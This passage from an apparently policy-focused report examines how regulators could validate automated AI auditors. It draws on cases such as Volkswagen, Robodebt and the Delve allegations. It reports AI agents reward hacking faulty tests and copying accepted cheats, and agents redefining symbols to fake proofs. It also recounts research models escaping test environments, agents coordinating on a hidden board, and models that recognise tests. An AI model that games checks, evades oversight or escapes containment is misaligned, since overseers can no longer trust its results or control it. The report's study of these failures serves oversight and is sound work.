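*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour outputs from related models even when people consider the outputs equally good. Related models also tend to be trained on similar data with similar methods, so they are likely to share factual errors and blind spots. If an auditor and its target both wrongly treat a dangerous laboratory method as harmless, the auditor will pass answers that recommend it.

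*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how shared errors affect automated grading by using one model's answers to mark those of other models. The model acting as judge counts a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. Each judge therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family.

Choosing an auditor from another company helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for effective sample size when cases are correlated, the panel was equivalent to 9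 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected from independent judges. The exact figures may not carry over to audits, because the task was very different and included some questions on which people disagree. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found shared errors in marking against a rubric, both across companies and between two different kinds of judge.

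Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of faulty models. If their misses are independent, 4% of faulty models will get past both auditors. If their misses have the correlation that Kohli found, about 10% will. Adding the second auditor then cuts misses by about half, whereas a regulator who assumed independence would expect a cut of 80%.

Comparing the auditors' reports won't reveal all the errors they share, because models that consistently make the same error don't contradict each other, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains. Detecting such errors requires ground truth from outside the models, or possibly evidence from their internal activity. In the 2026 audits for the hidden motive, the auditor, the target and the judge were all versions of Claude. People checked some of the judge's grades, but that can't correct for blind spots that the auditor and target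 share.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

A company might use separate agents to run compliance tests, write up the results and check them. The team may do poorly even if each agent does well alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a problem they could not complete.

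When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model.

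Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheating submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those submissions also cheated. The agents could still see code in the record that passed the faulty test. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were still more likely to cheat on new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of the others. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours and nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these networks moved to a second problem,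 all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82% cheated when the record labeled it as accepted.

About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which models cheat more may depend on the task.

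Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how an agent assigned to prove mathematical conjectures found that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Spread may matter less in other incidents. In 2026, OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exchanged messages on a hidden board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

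The same thing could happen in compliance work. Suppose an agent preparing a company's evidence under the pathogen law can't get a required test to run, so it makes up a plausible result. The software that checks the form accepts it because it checks only whether the form is complete. Agents working on the company's other models then see the accepted form as an example to follow. The errors would be concentrated in particular teams, so an inspector should sample files from many teams rather than many files from one team.

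Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure honest agents' warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected attempts to cheat from the record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this. A regulator should test the whole team with its shared records and checks, because a model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team.

### Planted faults and faults that arise naturally

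Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model for one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, whereas a fault that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Natural faults also don't come with a description that researchers can check an auditor's report against.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried to reduce this gap by studying 213 models that other people had adapted for various purposes and published on Hugging Face. They compared each model with its original version on 1,523 safety prompts to see whether the adaptation had made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report these changes, and found that the method also worked on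 models and categories of harm outside the training set. This gives auditors natural faults to look for, but only those that existing safety tests can measure. The scores also came from an AI judge.

Real incidents also provide test cases. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an automated auditor that tried to make a different model repeat the misbehaviour from each of the four steps in the Hugging Face attack. It reproduced some steps much more easily than others, and the second step took far more attempts. An auditor with a small computing budget might have missed that behaviour and reported that the model was safe.

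Planted faults can at least reveal which auditors fail. If an auditor can't find a fault that researchers have made fairly obvious, nobody should rely on it to find subtler ones. This holds as long as the planted faults are no harder to find than natural ones and are of a kind that matters. An auditor might fail to notice that a model defends the dignity of inanimate objects, one of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, and still be good at finding dangerous biological knowledge. A regulator should therefore plant the faults that its law is meant to prevent.

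A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because nobody knows how many faults the auditors missed. They have found some natural faults, including training data with mismatched languages that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English questions in Russian. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same method could work here. If one auditor finds 20 faults in a model, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two auditors have found 25 between them, so about five remain unfound. If the auditors tend to miss the same faults, however, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

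### A study that could certify an automated auditor

To certify an auditor, a regulator would first define what the certificate covers. For the pathogen law, it might cover finding a hidden ability to help novices make pathogens, in language models, by an auditor with the model's weights and a fixed computing budget. An organisation independent of both AI developers and auditing vendors would then assemble a secret collection of models from several developers:

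- models with the dangerous ability, which researchers have trained in different ways to hide it
- models without the ability that have been through similar training, to measure false alarms
- models with naturally arising faults that experts have confirmed

Training a model to hide an ability takes fewer resources than proving that the ability exists. Once an uplift trial has shown that a model has the ability, researchers can train several versions to hide it and check that they can restore it. These versions resemble each other, so the regulator would still need uplift trials of models from many different sources.

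The study would compare the automated auditor alone, human experts alone, and experts working with the auditor, all with the same deadline. None of them would know what share of the models was faulty, and each would have to give one verdict per model, with evidence, rather than ten guesses. In Anthropic's sabotage test, the agent and a person together did much better than the agent alone, so a certificate for the combination should not cover the agent by itself.

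People would compare the auditor's verdicts with the known answers. An AI judge could do some of the marking if it agreed with people on new reports after the organisers had finalised its instructions. The organisers would report separate results for targets related to the auditor's own model, and the regulator could bar an auditor from examining such targets if it missed more faults in them. If the auditor consists of several agents, the organisers would also plant a false report, marked as accepted, in the agents' shared record and count how many agents copied it.

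The auditor would also have to meet the conditions for any compliance tool, including error limits set in advance, attempts by outside teams to fool it, and retests after updates. After certification, the regulator would compare the auditor's past reports with any faults discovered later. This is the most direct check on whether an auditor that finds planted faults also finds natural ones.

The tools tested on AuditBench would probably fail such a study, since even the best missed about 40% of the planted behaviours with ten guesses each. A regulator can still use what an uncertified auditor finds. If the auditor produces a transcript of a model giving laboratory instructions, a biologist can check the instructions, even if the auditor is generally unreliable. If the auditor reports finding nothing, there is no such evidence to check, so the report should carry no legal weight until the auditor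 has passed the study.

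## What happens when automation is adopted without evidence

Companies and governments have often automated checks before anyone knew whether the automation worked. The best-known failures involved little or no AI, so they are better evidence of how institutions treat automated results than of what AI can do.

### False assurance: Delve

American companies often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's security controls. Delve, a start-up, sold software that it said would get companies through these audits in days. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

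In March 2026 an anonymous client accused the company of faking the work. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleged that the platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place and drafted the auditors' conclusions, and that the audit firms signed without checking. The client's company could publish a web page describing its security before doing any of the work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, although the client's company had only run a vulnerability scan.

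The accusers based much of their case on leaked audit reports. They say 493 of 494 used the same boilerplate text, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. WeMoral sells whistleblowing software and treats the accusations as fact. The leak included 259 Type II reports, which are supposed to show that controls worked over a period of months. All 259 reportedly contained the same typo and used the same meaningless string of letters for test data.

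Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not issue audit reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and write the final opinions. It describes the pre-filled minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct, and argues that reports based on the same standards will naturally share wording. In a later statement, Delve said the anonymous posts used fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots.

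Shared wording fits both accounts. Even the typing error could have come from an auditor's template, which Delve says it uses. If the leaked files are genuine, identical nonsense in the test data of 259 unrelated companies would be much harder to explain. Professional standards also limit the defence of standardisation. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, which doesn't name Delve, explains that audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures do not meet those standards.

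The known legal claims are still only allegations. Law360's *Aaron C. Christian (Dallas, TX)*, a lawyer's case listing, includes a suit filed in federal court in Texas on 5 April 2026 against Mercor, an AI recruiting company that had suffered a data breach. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the amended complaint also names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM, the software through which attackers reached Mercor's data. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, and the complaint alleges that Delve fabricated them. When ComplianceHub.Wiki described the case that spring, no court had found any defendant liable. WeMoral reports that a class action filed in California on 21 April also names Delve. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator has dropped Delve, and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers are moving to rivals, but these business decisions don't establish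 fraud.

Even if the certifications were worthless, the plaintiffs would still have to connect them to the breach. The attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM's code, and a thorough audit might not have prevented that.

If the allegations are true, the case closely resembles a safe harbour for AI compliance tools. In both, the company that wants to pass chooses and pays for the software, a pass is worth money, and the people who rely on the result see only a certificate. Delve's customers could have gained the "false sense of compliance" that Tao and colleagues feared from free AI Act checkers, and passed it on to their own customers. The technology is less similar. DeepDelver says the product had almost no real AI, which Delve disputes, so the case isn't evidence that AI can't assess security. DeepDelver also says the platform's chatbot warned more than half the time that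 the evidence was insufficient.

AI regulators can learn from the profession's response. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now warns that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a reviewer sees warning signs such as unreasonably fast audits, it suggests steps such as comparing about five files from different partners in the firm with one another and with the previous year's reports. A regulator could compare AI companies' risk assessments in the same way. Each might look careful on its own, and only a comparison would reveal that ten companies with very different models had submitted the same analysis.

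### Optimising for the test: Volkswagen

Volkswagen's laboratory results were genuine, but the company had programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during tests than on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in normal driving. The team put portable gas analysers in three cars and drove them through cities, on motorways and up hills in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board.

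The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road. That made two innocent explanations less likely: that the portable equipment read too high, and that no diesel car could meet the limit in real driving.

Regulators still needed more than a year to get an explanation. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. California's engineers then tested an updated car in the laboratory by repeating one phase of the standard test many times, and emissions rose as the test went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels, and pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been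 running. The first of these cars dated from the 2009 model year, so the official test had failed to reveal the problem for about six years.

A test can lose its value without any fraud. The same non-profit compared official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars with drivers' real fuel use. Real emissions were about 9% higher than the official figures in 2001 and about 42% higher in 2015. Much of the growth in this gap came from manufacturers making better use of the tolerances the test procedure allowed. A regulator that watched only the official figures would have overestimated how much the cars were improving.

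This case is probably the closest of them to testing AI models, because models can also recognise many tests. Investigators who suspect a company can look for an instruction in its source code, but a model's weights may contain no such instruction.

The way to catch it is similar in both fields. An independent group needs to measure the product in normal use, vary the official test in ways the company can't predict, and include a comparison product from another developer. The West Virginia team needed only a car that anyone could buy or borrow. Outside researchers can buy access to a chatbot just as easily, but the model may respond to their ordinary use as if it were a test, and the developer can close their accounts. Measuring real use properly would require records of what users asked and what the model did, and the developer owns those records.

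### Errors at scale: Robodebt and MiDAS

Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system automated enforcement against individuals, not companies' compliance, but in both cases the government acted on automated results before it knew how often they were wrong.

Robodebt looked for people who had earned more than they reported while receiving welfare benefits. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office's records often covered a whole year. The system spread the recorded income evenly across the period and compared the fortnightly average with what the person had reported. If the two differed and the person couldn't disprove the average, the government demanded repayment.

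The method is right only when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a person has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits, then finds a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would record A$1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight on benefits, although every report was accurate. People with irregular work were among the most likely to need benefits, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was used on.

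Staff had previously checked such differences, for example by asking employers for pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system sent about 20,000 notices a week at its peak. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

Nobody established how many of the debts were for the wrong amount. Early in the scheme, the government acknowledged that about 20% of the people who received a first letter owed nothing once they explained the difference. That figure leaves out people who owed nothing but could not find old payslips or gave up. The share of debts that were unlawful was much higher, because income averaging alone was never a lawful basis for a debt.

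The government took years to correct the scheme despite early warnings. Government lawyers raised doubts in 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal member ruled in March 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal such rulings, which kept them out of the higher courts, and it went on using the method. It stopped in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court, and refunds followed in 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023, and the government agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation in September 2025, nine years after the full scheme started.

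Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared what workers and employers had reported, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over a quarter, the same mistake as in Robodebt. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer checked. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human review. The worker then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could seize wages and tax refunds.

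The agency later reviewed its fraud findings:

| How the agency had reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Share without fraud | Approximate number without fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Some of these people may have been overpaid by mistake, but they had not committed fraud. The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, nearly two years after it started making them, and finished the review in 2017. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

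Neither system used what people would now call advanced AI, and a more capable model would not have made an unlawful rule lawful. The systems failed because officials acted on inferences they had not checked against payslips or other ground truth. Checking even 20 cases by hand would almost certainly have revealed an 85% error rate.

The people Robodebt and MiDAS wrongly accused knew it and complained, yet correction still took years. When an AI compliance tool wrongly passes a dangerous model, the company has no reason to complain. If the tool wrongly fails a model, the company would probably challenge the result much faster than welfare recipients could, because it has lawyers. Almost all the pressure on a vendor to adjust its tool would therefore be towards leniency.

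### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many proposals rely on a human reviewer to catch a tool's mistakes. MiDAS's 44% error rate in cases with some human involvement suggests that such involvement is a poor guarantee. The gap between that rate and the 85% for fully automated cases doesn't measure how much the staff helped, because the two groups of cases may have been different to begin with.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that usually worked. When it failed to announce an event, they noticed the event only 59% of the time, while students without the aid noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid instead recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

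Professionals also defer to wrong automated suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Even very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of scans correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%. The researchers gave wrong suggestions for 12 scans. A good product would make fewer mistakes, but rarer mistakes might be even harder to catch.

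An AICPA vice-president described a similar problem in security audits, telling the Journal of Accountancy that some firms rely too heavily on third-party platforms without applying the professional judgement that the standards require. Deferring to a platform also saves auditors time, so training alone may not fix the problem.

### Lost skills, few vendors and narrower rules

Reviewers can only check a tool if they can still do the work themselves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found a type of growth that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients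 or workload could explain part of the drop. The result is still worrying because the drop happened within months and the doctors were experienced.

An institution can also lose the people who can check an automated system by laying them off. Michigan's unemployment agency cut about a third of its staff around the time that MiDAS arrived, according to press accounts, and then had to review more than 60,000 cases. A regulator that plans to save money with a compliance tool should keep enough examiners to re-test it and regularly give them some cases to handle without it, even though this reduces the savings.

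When companies depend on a few vendors, one vendor's mistake can affect many of them at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. A faulty update to a compliance tool would be harder to notice because the tool would keep producing verdicts, and companies would release models based on them.

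A market can also be concentrated when customers appear to have a choice. Delve says its customers can use any auditor they like, but DeepDelver alleges that over 99% of them went through one of two firms in the previous six months. Delve's customers could at least switch to one of several other sellers of SOC 2 software, and LiteLLM announced after the breach that it would seek new certifications through a competitor. Companies could have no alternative if a regulator had approved only one pathogen tool. A regulator could approve a tool in stages to limit how many models depend on it before its faults appear. It could also say in advance what companies must do if it withdraws approval, much as the Acid Rain Program does for a broken emissions monitor.

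The last of the slower risks is that rules narrow to what the tools can check. Direct evidence from AI regulation is lacking, since few such tools have any legal role, but American schools provide a reasonable parallel. A 2002 law made test scores in reading and mathematics the main measure of schools. In a Center on Education Policy survey five years later, 62% of school districts said they had increased teaching time in those subjects in elementary schools, and 44% said they had cut time from others, such as science and history, although nobody had decided that science mattered less.

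AI regulation has the same weakness, since COMPL-AI could not measure human oversight or how well a model's answers can be explained. If a score from such a tool became the usual proof of compliance, companies would have little reason to spend money on either. Narrowing a vague duty to what a tool can measure may be worthwhile if the duty otherwise has no effect in practice. But legislators should do this openly and keep someone responsible for the duties that no tool covers.

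### The case for automating anyway

These failures should be compared with the work of real human auditors, not an ideal one. According to the accusers, human auditors signed all of Delve's reports, so the case counts against the audit firms at least as much as against the software. In February 2026, before the accusations, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warned accountants about rushed examinations and about conflicts of interest when a platform refers clients to them.

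Financial audits also often fall short. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, found in 2023 that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits it reviewed. This figure overstates how often accounts are wrong, because the board picks riskier audits to review and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, these failures occurred in expensive audits under a strict regulator.

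In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared auditors' pollution reports with independent measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same smokestacks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers re-measure a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

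If AI companies choose and pay for their own compliance tools, the vendors will have clients to please, much as the auditors in Gujarat did, even though the software itself has none. The study is good evidence that it matters who pays, but weak evidence for replacing people with software. It also shows that human auditing can improve quickly without any new technology, so a fair evaluation should compare automation with reformed human audits as well as current ones.

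Cost is a better argument for automation. An audit has a large fixed cost, so it takes a bigger share of a small company's budget. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 and eventually paid $6,000, which included a second certification and a penetration test. If a thorough audit costs several times that, many start-ups would go without one, and a sound automated check would be better than no audit. However, Trebbi and Zhang (2022), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that compliance takes the largest share of the wage bill at firms with around 500 employees. Legislators often exempt the smallest firms, so the companies that would gain most from cheap tools may be those just large enough for the rules to cover.

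Waiting for evidence can also let dangerous models through. In the earlier example, overstretched experts stop 19% of dangerous models, while a tool would stop 80%. If developers submit 20 dangerous models during a two-year validation study, the experts stop about four and the tool would have stopped 16, so the delay lets through about 12 more. This is a strong reason to allow the use of unproven tools, but not to give them legal weight, because companies and the regulator can run the tool throughout the study and investigate whatever it flags.

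### A comparison that would decide between them

Error rates alone are not enough to judge automation, because automation also changes how many decisions are made and how long mistakes last. If a system makes *n* decisions a year, a share *e* of them are wrong, and the fault goes uncorrected for *t* years, it makes roughly *n* × *e* × *t* wrong decisions.

Suppose people make 20,000 decisions a year and get 10% of them, or 2,000, wrong. A tool that makes 20,000 decisions a week and gets only 1% wrong makes 10,400 mistakes a year. It also makes over a million correct decisions a year, which may be well worth the extra mistakes. But if its mistakes are systematic and take three years to correct, as with Robodebt, over 31,000 people or companies will have received a wrong decision. A regulator can reduce that number by making the tool more accurate or, often more cheaply, by finding its mistakes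 sooner.

A useful trial would randomly assign companies to current human audits, human audits reformed along the lines of the Gujarat study, or the tool with a human reviewer. Independent examiners would re-check a random sample from each group without seeing the first verdict. Because companies have reason to hide real violations, some volunteer companies would submit files in which the organisers had planted violations. The organisers would record the violations each method missed, the companies it wrongly flagged, the full cost to firms of different sizes, and how long mistakes went uncorrected. For violations too rare to appear in the sample, such as a model that can help make pathogens, they would have to rely on the planted cases.

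The regulator would have a strong case for relying on the tool if it missed no more violations than the reformed auditors, cost smaller firms much less, and had its mistakes corrected at least as quickly as theirs. If the tool did better than the current auditors but not the reformed ones, the regulator would have to compare the cost of reforming the audits with the cost of running and checking the tool. A tool that did well on average but missed the same planted violation at every company should not replace human audits for that kind of violation, however cheap it was.

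## Who supplies the evidence and how law can produce more

Regulators rarely run their own studies of AI models or compliance tools. They depend on findings sent in by researchers, companies and campaigners, on evaluators to whom AI companies choose to give access, and on reports that companies must file by law. What regulators know therefore depends partly on who chooses to write to them and who controls the data.

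### What reaches US agencies in public comments

US federal agencies generally have to publish a draft rule, invite written comments and consider them before finalizing the rule. Anyone can comment, so this is the most open route from a researcher to a regulator. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington studied 2,664 comments on 40 dockets, the public files of responses to a proposed rule or a request for information. They used a language model to extract citations from the comments, then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites.

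A business comment of typical length contained about four citations. Most other organisations cited considerably more at the same length:

| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times as many |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

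Universities cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. Trade associations cited research about as often as businesses did, but they cited legal sources at 3.3 times the business rate and government resources at 2.3 times. Companies may leave citing evidence to the associations that represent them. If so, the business figures understate what industry as a whole submits.

Preprints, or papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the research citations, and this share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the 921 preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more probably will, because many are recent. An agency that ignored preprints would lose much of the current research in a field where results can go out of date within months. It could instead give more weight to preprints whose results other researchers can check by re-running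 the code on the same data.

More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them made 54.8% of these self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. Self-citation can lead an agency to mistake one organisation's work for a broad literature. It is not improper, though, since a laboratory that has run the only trial on a question has to cite itself.

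In Tran and colleagues' data, universities' own work accounted for 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures don't support the paper's statement that businesses most often refer to their own research. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5% of universities'. That comparison includes only 117 business self-citations, and Tran and colleagues treat it as a lead for further study.

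### Honest brokers, issue advocates and influence

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns using two roles that the political scientist Roger Pielke described. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choices towards a particular policy, while an honest broker widens them by setting out several options and the evidence on each. Suppose an agency asks for comments on a tool for checking models under the pathogen law. An issue advocate working for the vendor might submit three studies in which the tool did well. An honest broker would add the studies in which it failed, and compare the tool with expert examination and uplift trials.

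Tran and colleagues describe businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite less and rely mostly on websites. They describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite every kind of source at two to three times the business rate. That is weak evidence of honest brokering, since a campaign group could cite fifty papers, statutes and news reports that all support a ban. To tell the roles apart, researchers would have to check which policies each comment discusses and whether it includes evidence against the one it prefers, which Tran and colleagues did not record. They also suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations rather than whole sectors.

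Citation counts miss evidence that has no citation, such as unpublished test results that a company includes in its comment, which may give the agency facts that nobody else has. The websites category combines technical reports with news stories. Tran and colleagues also left out 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, so the results describe the longer comments that organisations tend to write.

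Even a perfect count would not measure influence. Many of the 40 dockets have not led to a rule, so there is often no outcome to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. It found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Other studies have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press, so a company that cites little may still get the rule it wants.

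Researchers have some reason to comment anyway. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Someone who has tested a compliance tool should therefore include the numbers of cases, misses and false alarms in the comment itself, so officials can use them without having to find the paper.

*Troubling translation* (Oduro, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) studied two efforts to connect researchers with policymakers and concluded that success depends on building relationships as well as simplifying findings. One was a consortium at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a Tech Policy Press article by someone who helped found NIST's AI safety work in 2023, credits the consortium with spreading good practice among more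 than 200 organisations. Better relationships among these organisations did not fix one failure the article acknowledges. NIST needed evaluation teams working inside the leading AI companies, but its small team had neither the money nor the access.

### Access to models and the independence of evaluators

The companies that build the most advanced models hold most of the evidence about those models. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz (2026), in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

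Outside researchers can test a released model through an ordinary account, but the company can restrict the account and block the kinds of request that reveal faults, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators who work by invitation often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it, so a company and an evaluator can both claim to follow the code while disagreeing about what it requires.

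Evaluators have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo proposes embedding evaluators in the company with the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first reason is hard to dispute. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a test just before public release would have come after the attack.

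By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, and more than 100 researchers and practitioners had signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with those companies, and whose payment doesn't depend on their findings. It also says that evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, access and terms of work, and that companies should admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

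These conditions address payments made during an evaluation better than rewards the evaluator hopes for afterwards. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the forum's separate, longer standard on the same grounds. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors to an evaluator may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that it won't be invited back after a harsh report. American law on financial auditing offers a partial remedy for the job offers. It bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. To address the worry about future invitations, a regulator would have to decide who evaluates which company.

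On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. It presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September. All of this remains voluntary, so OpenAI can change it.

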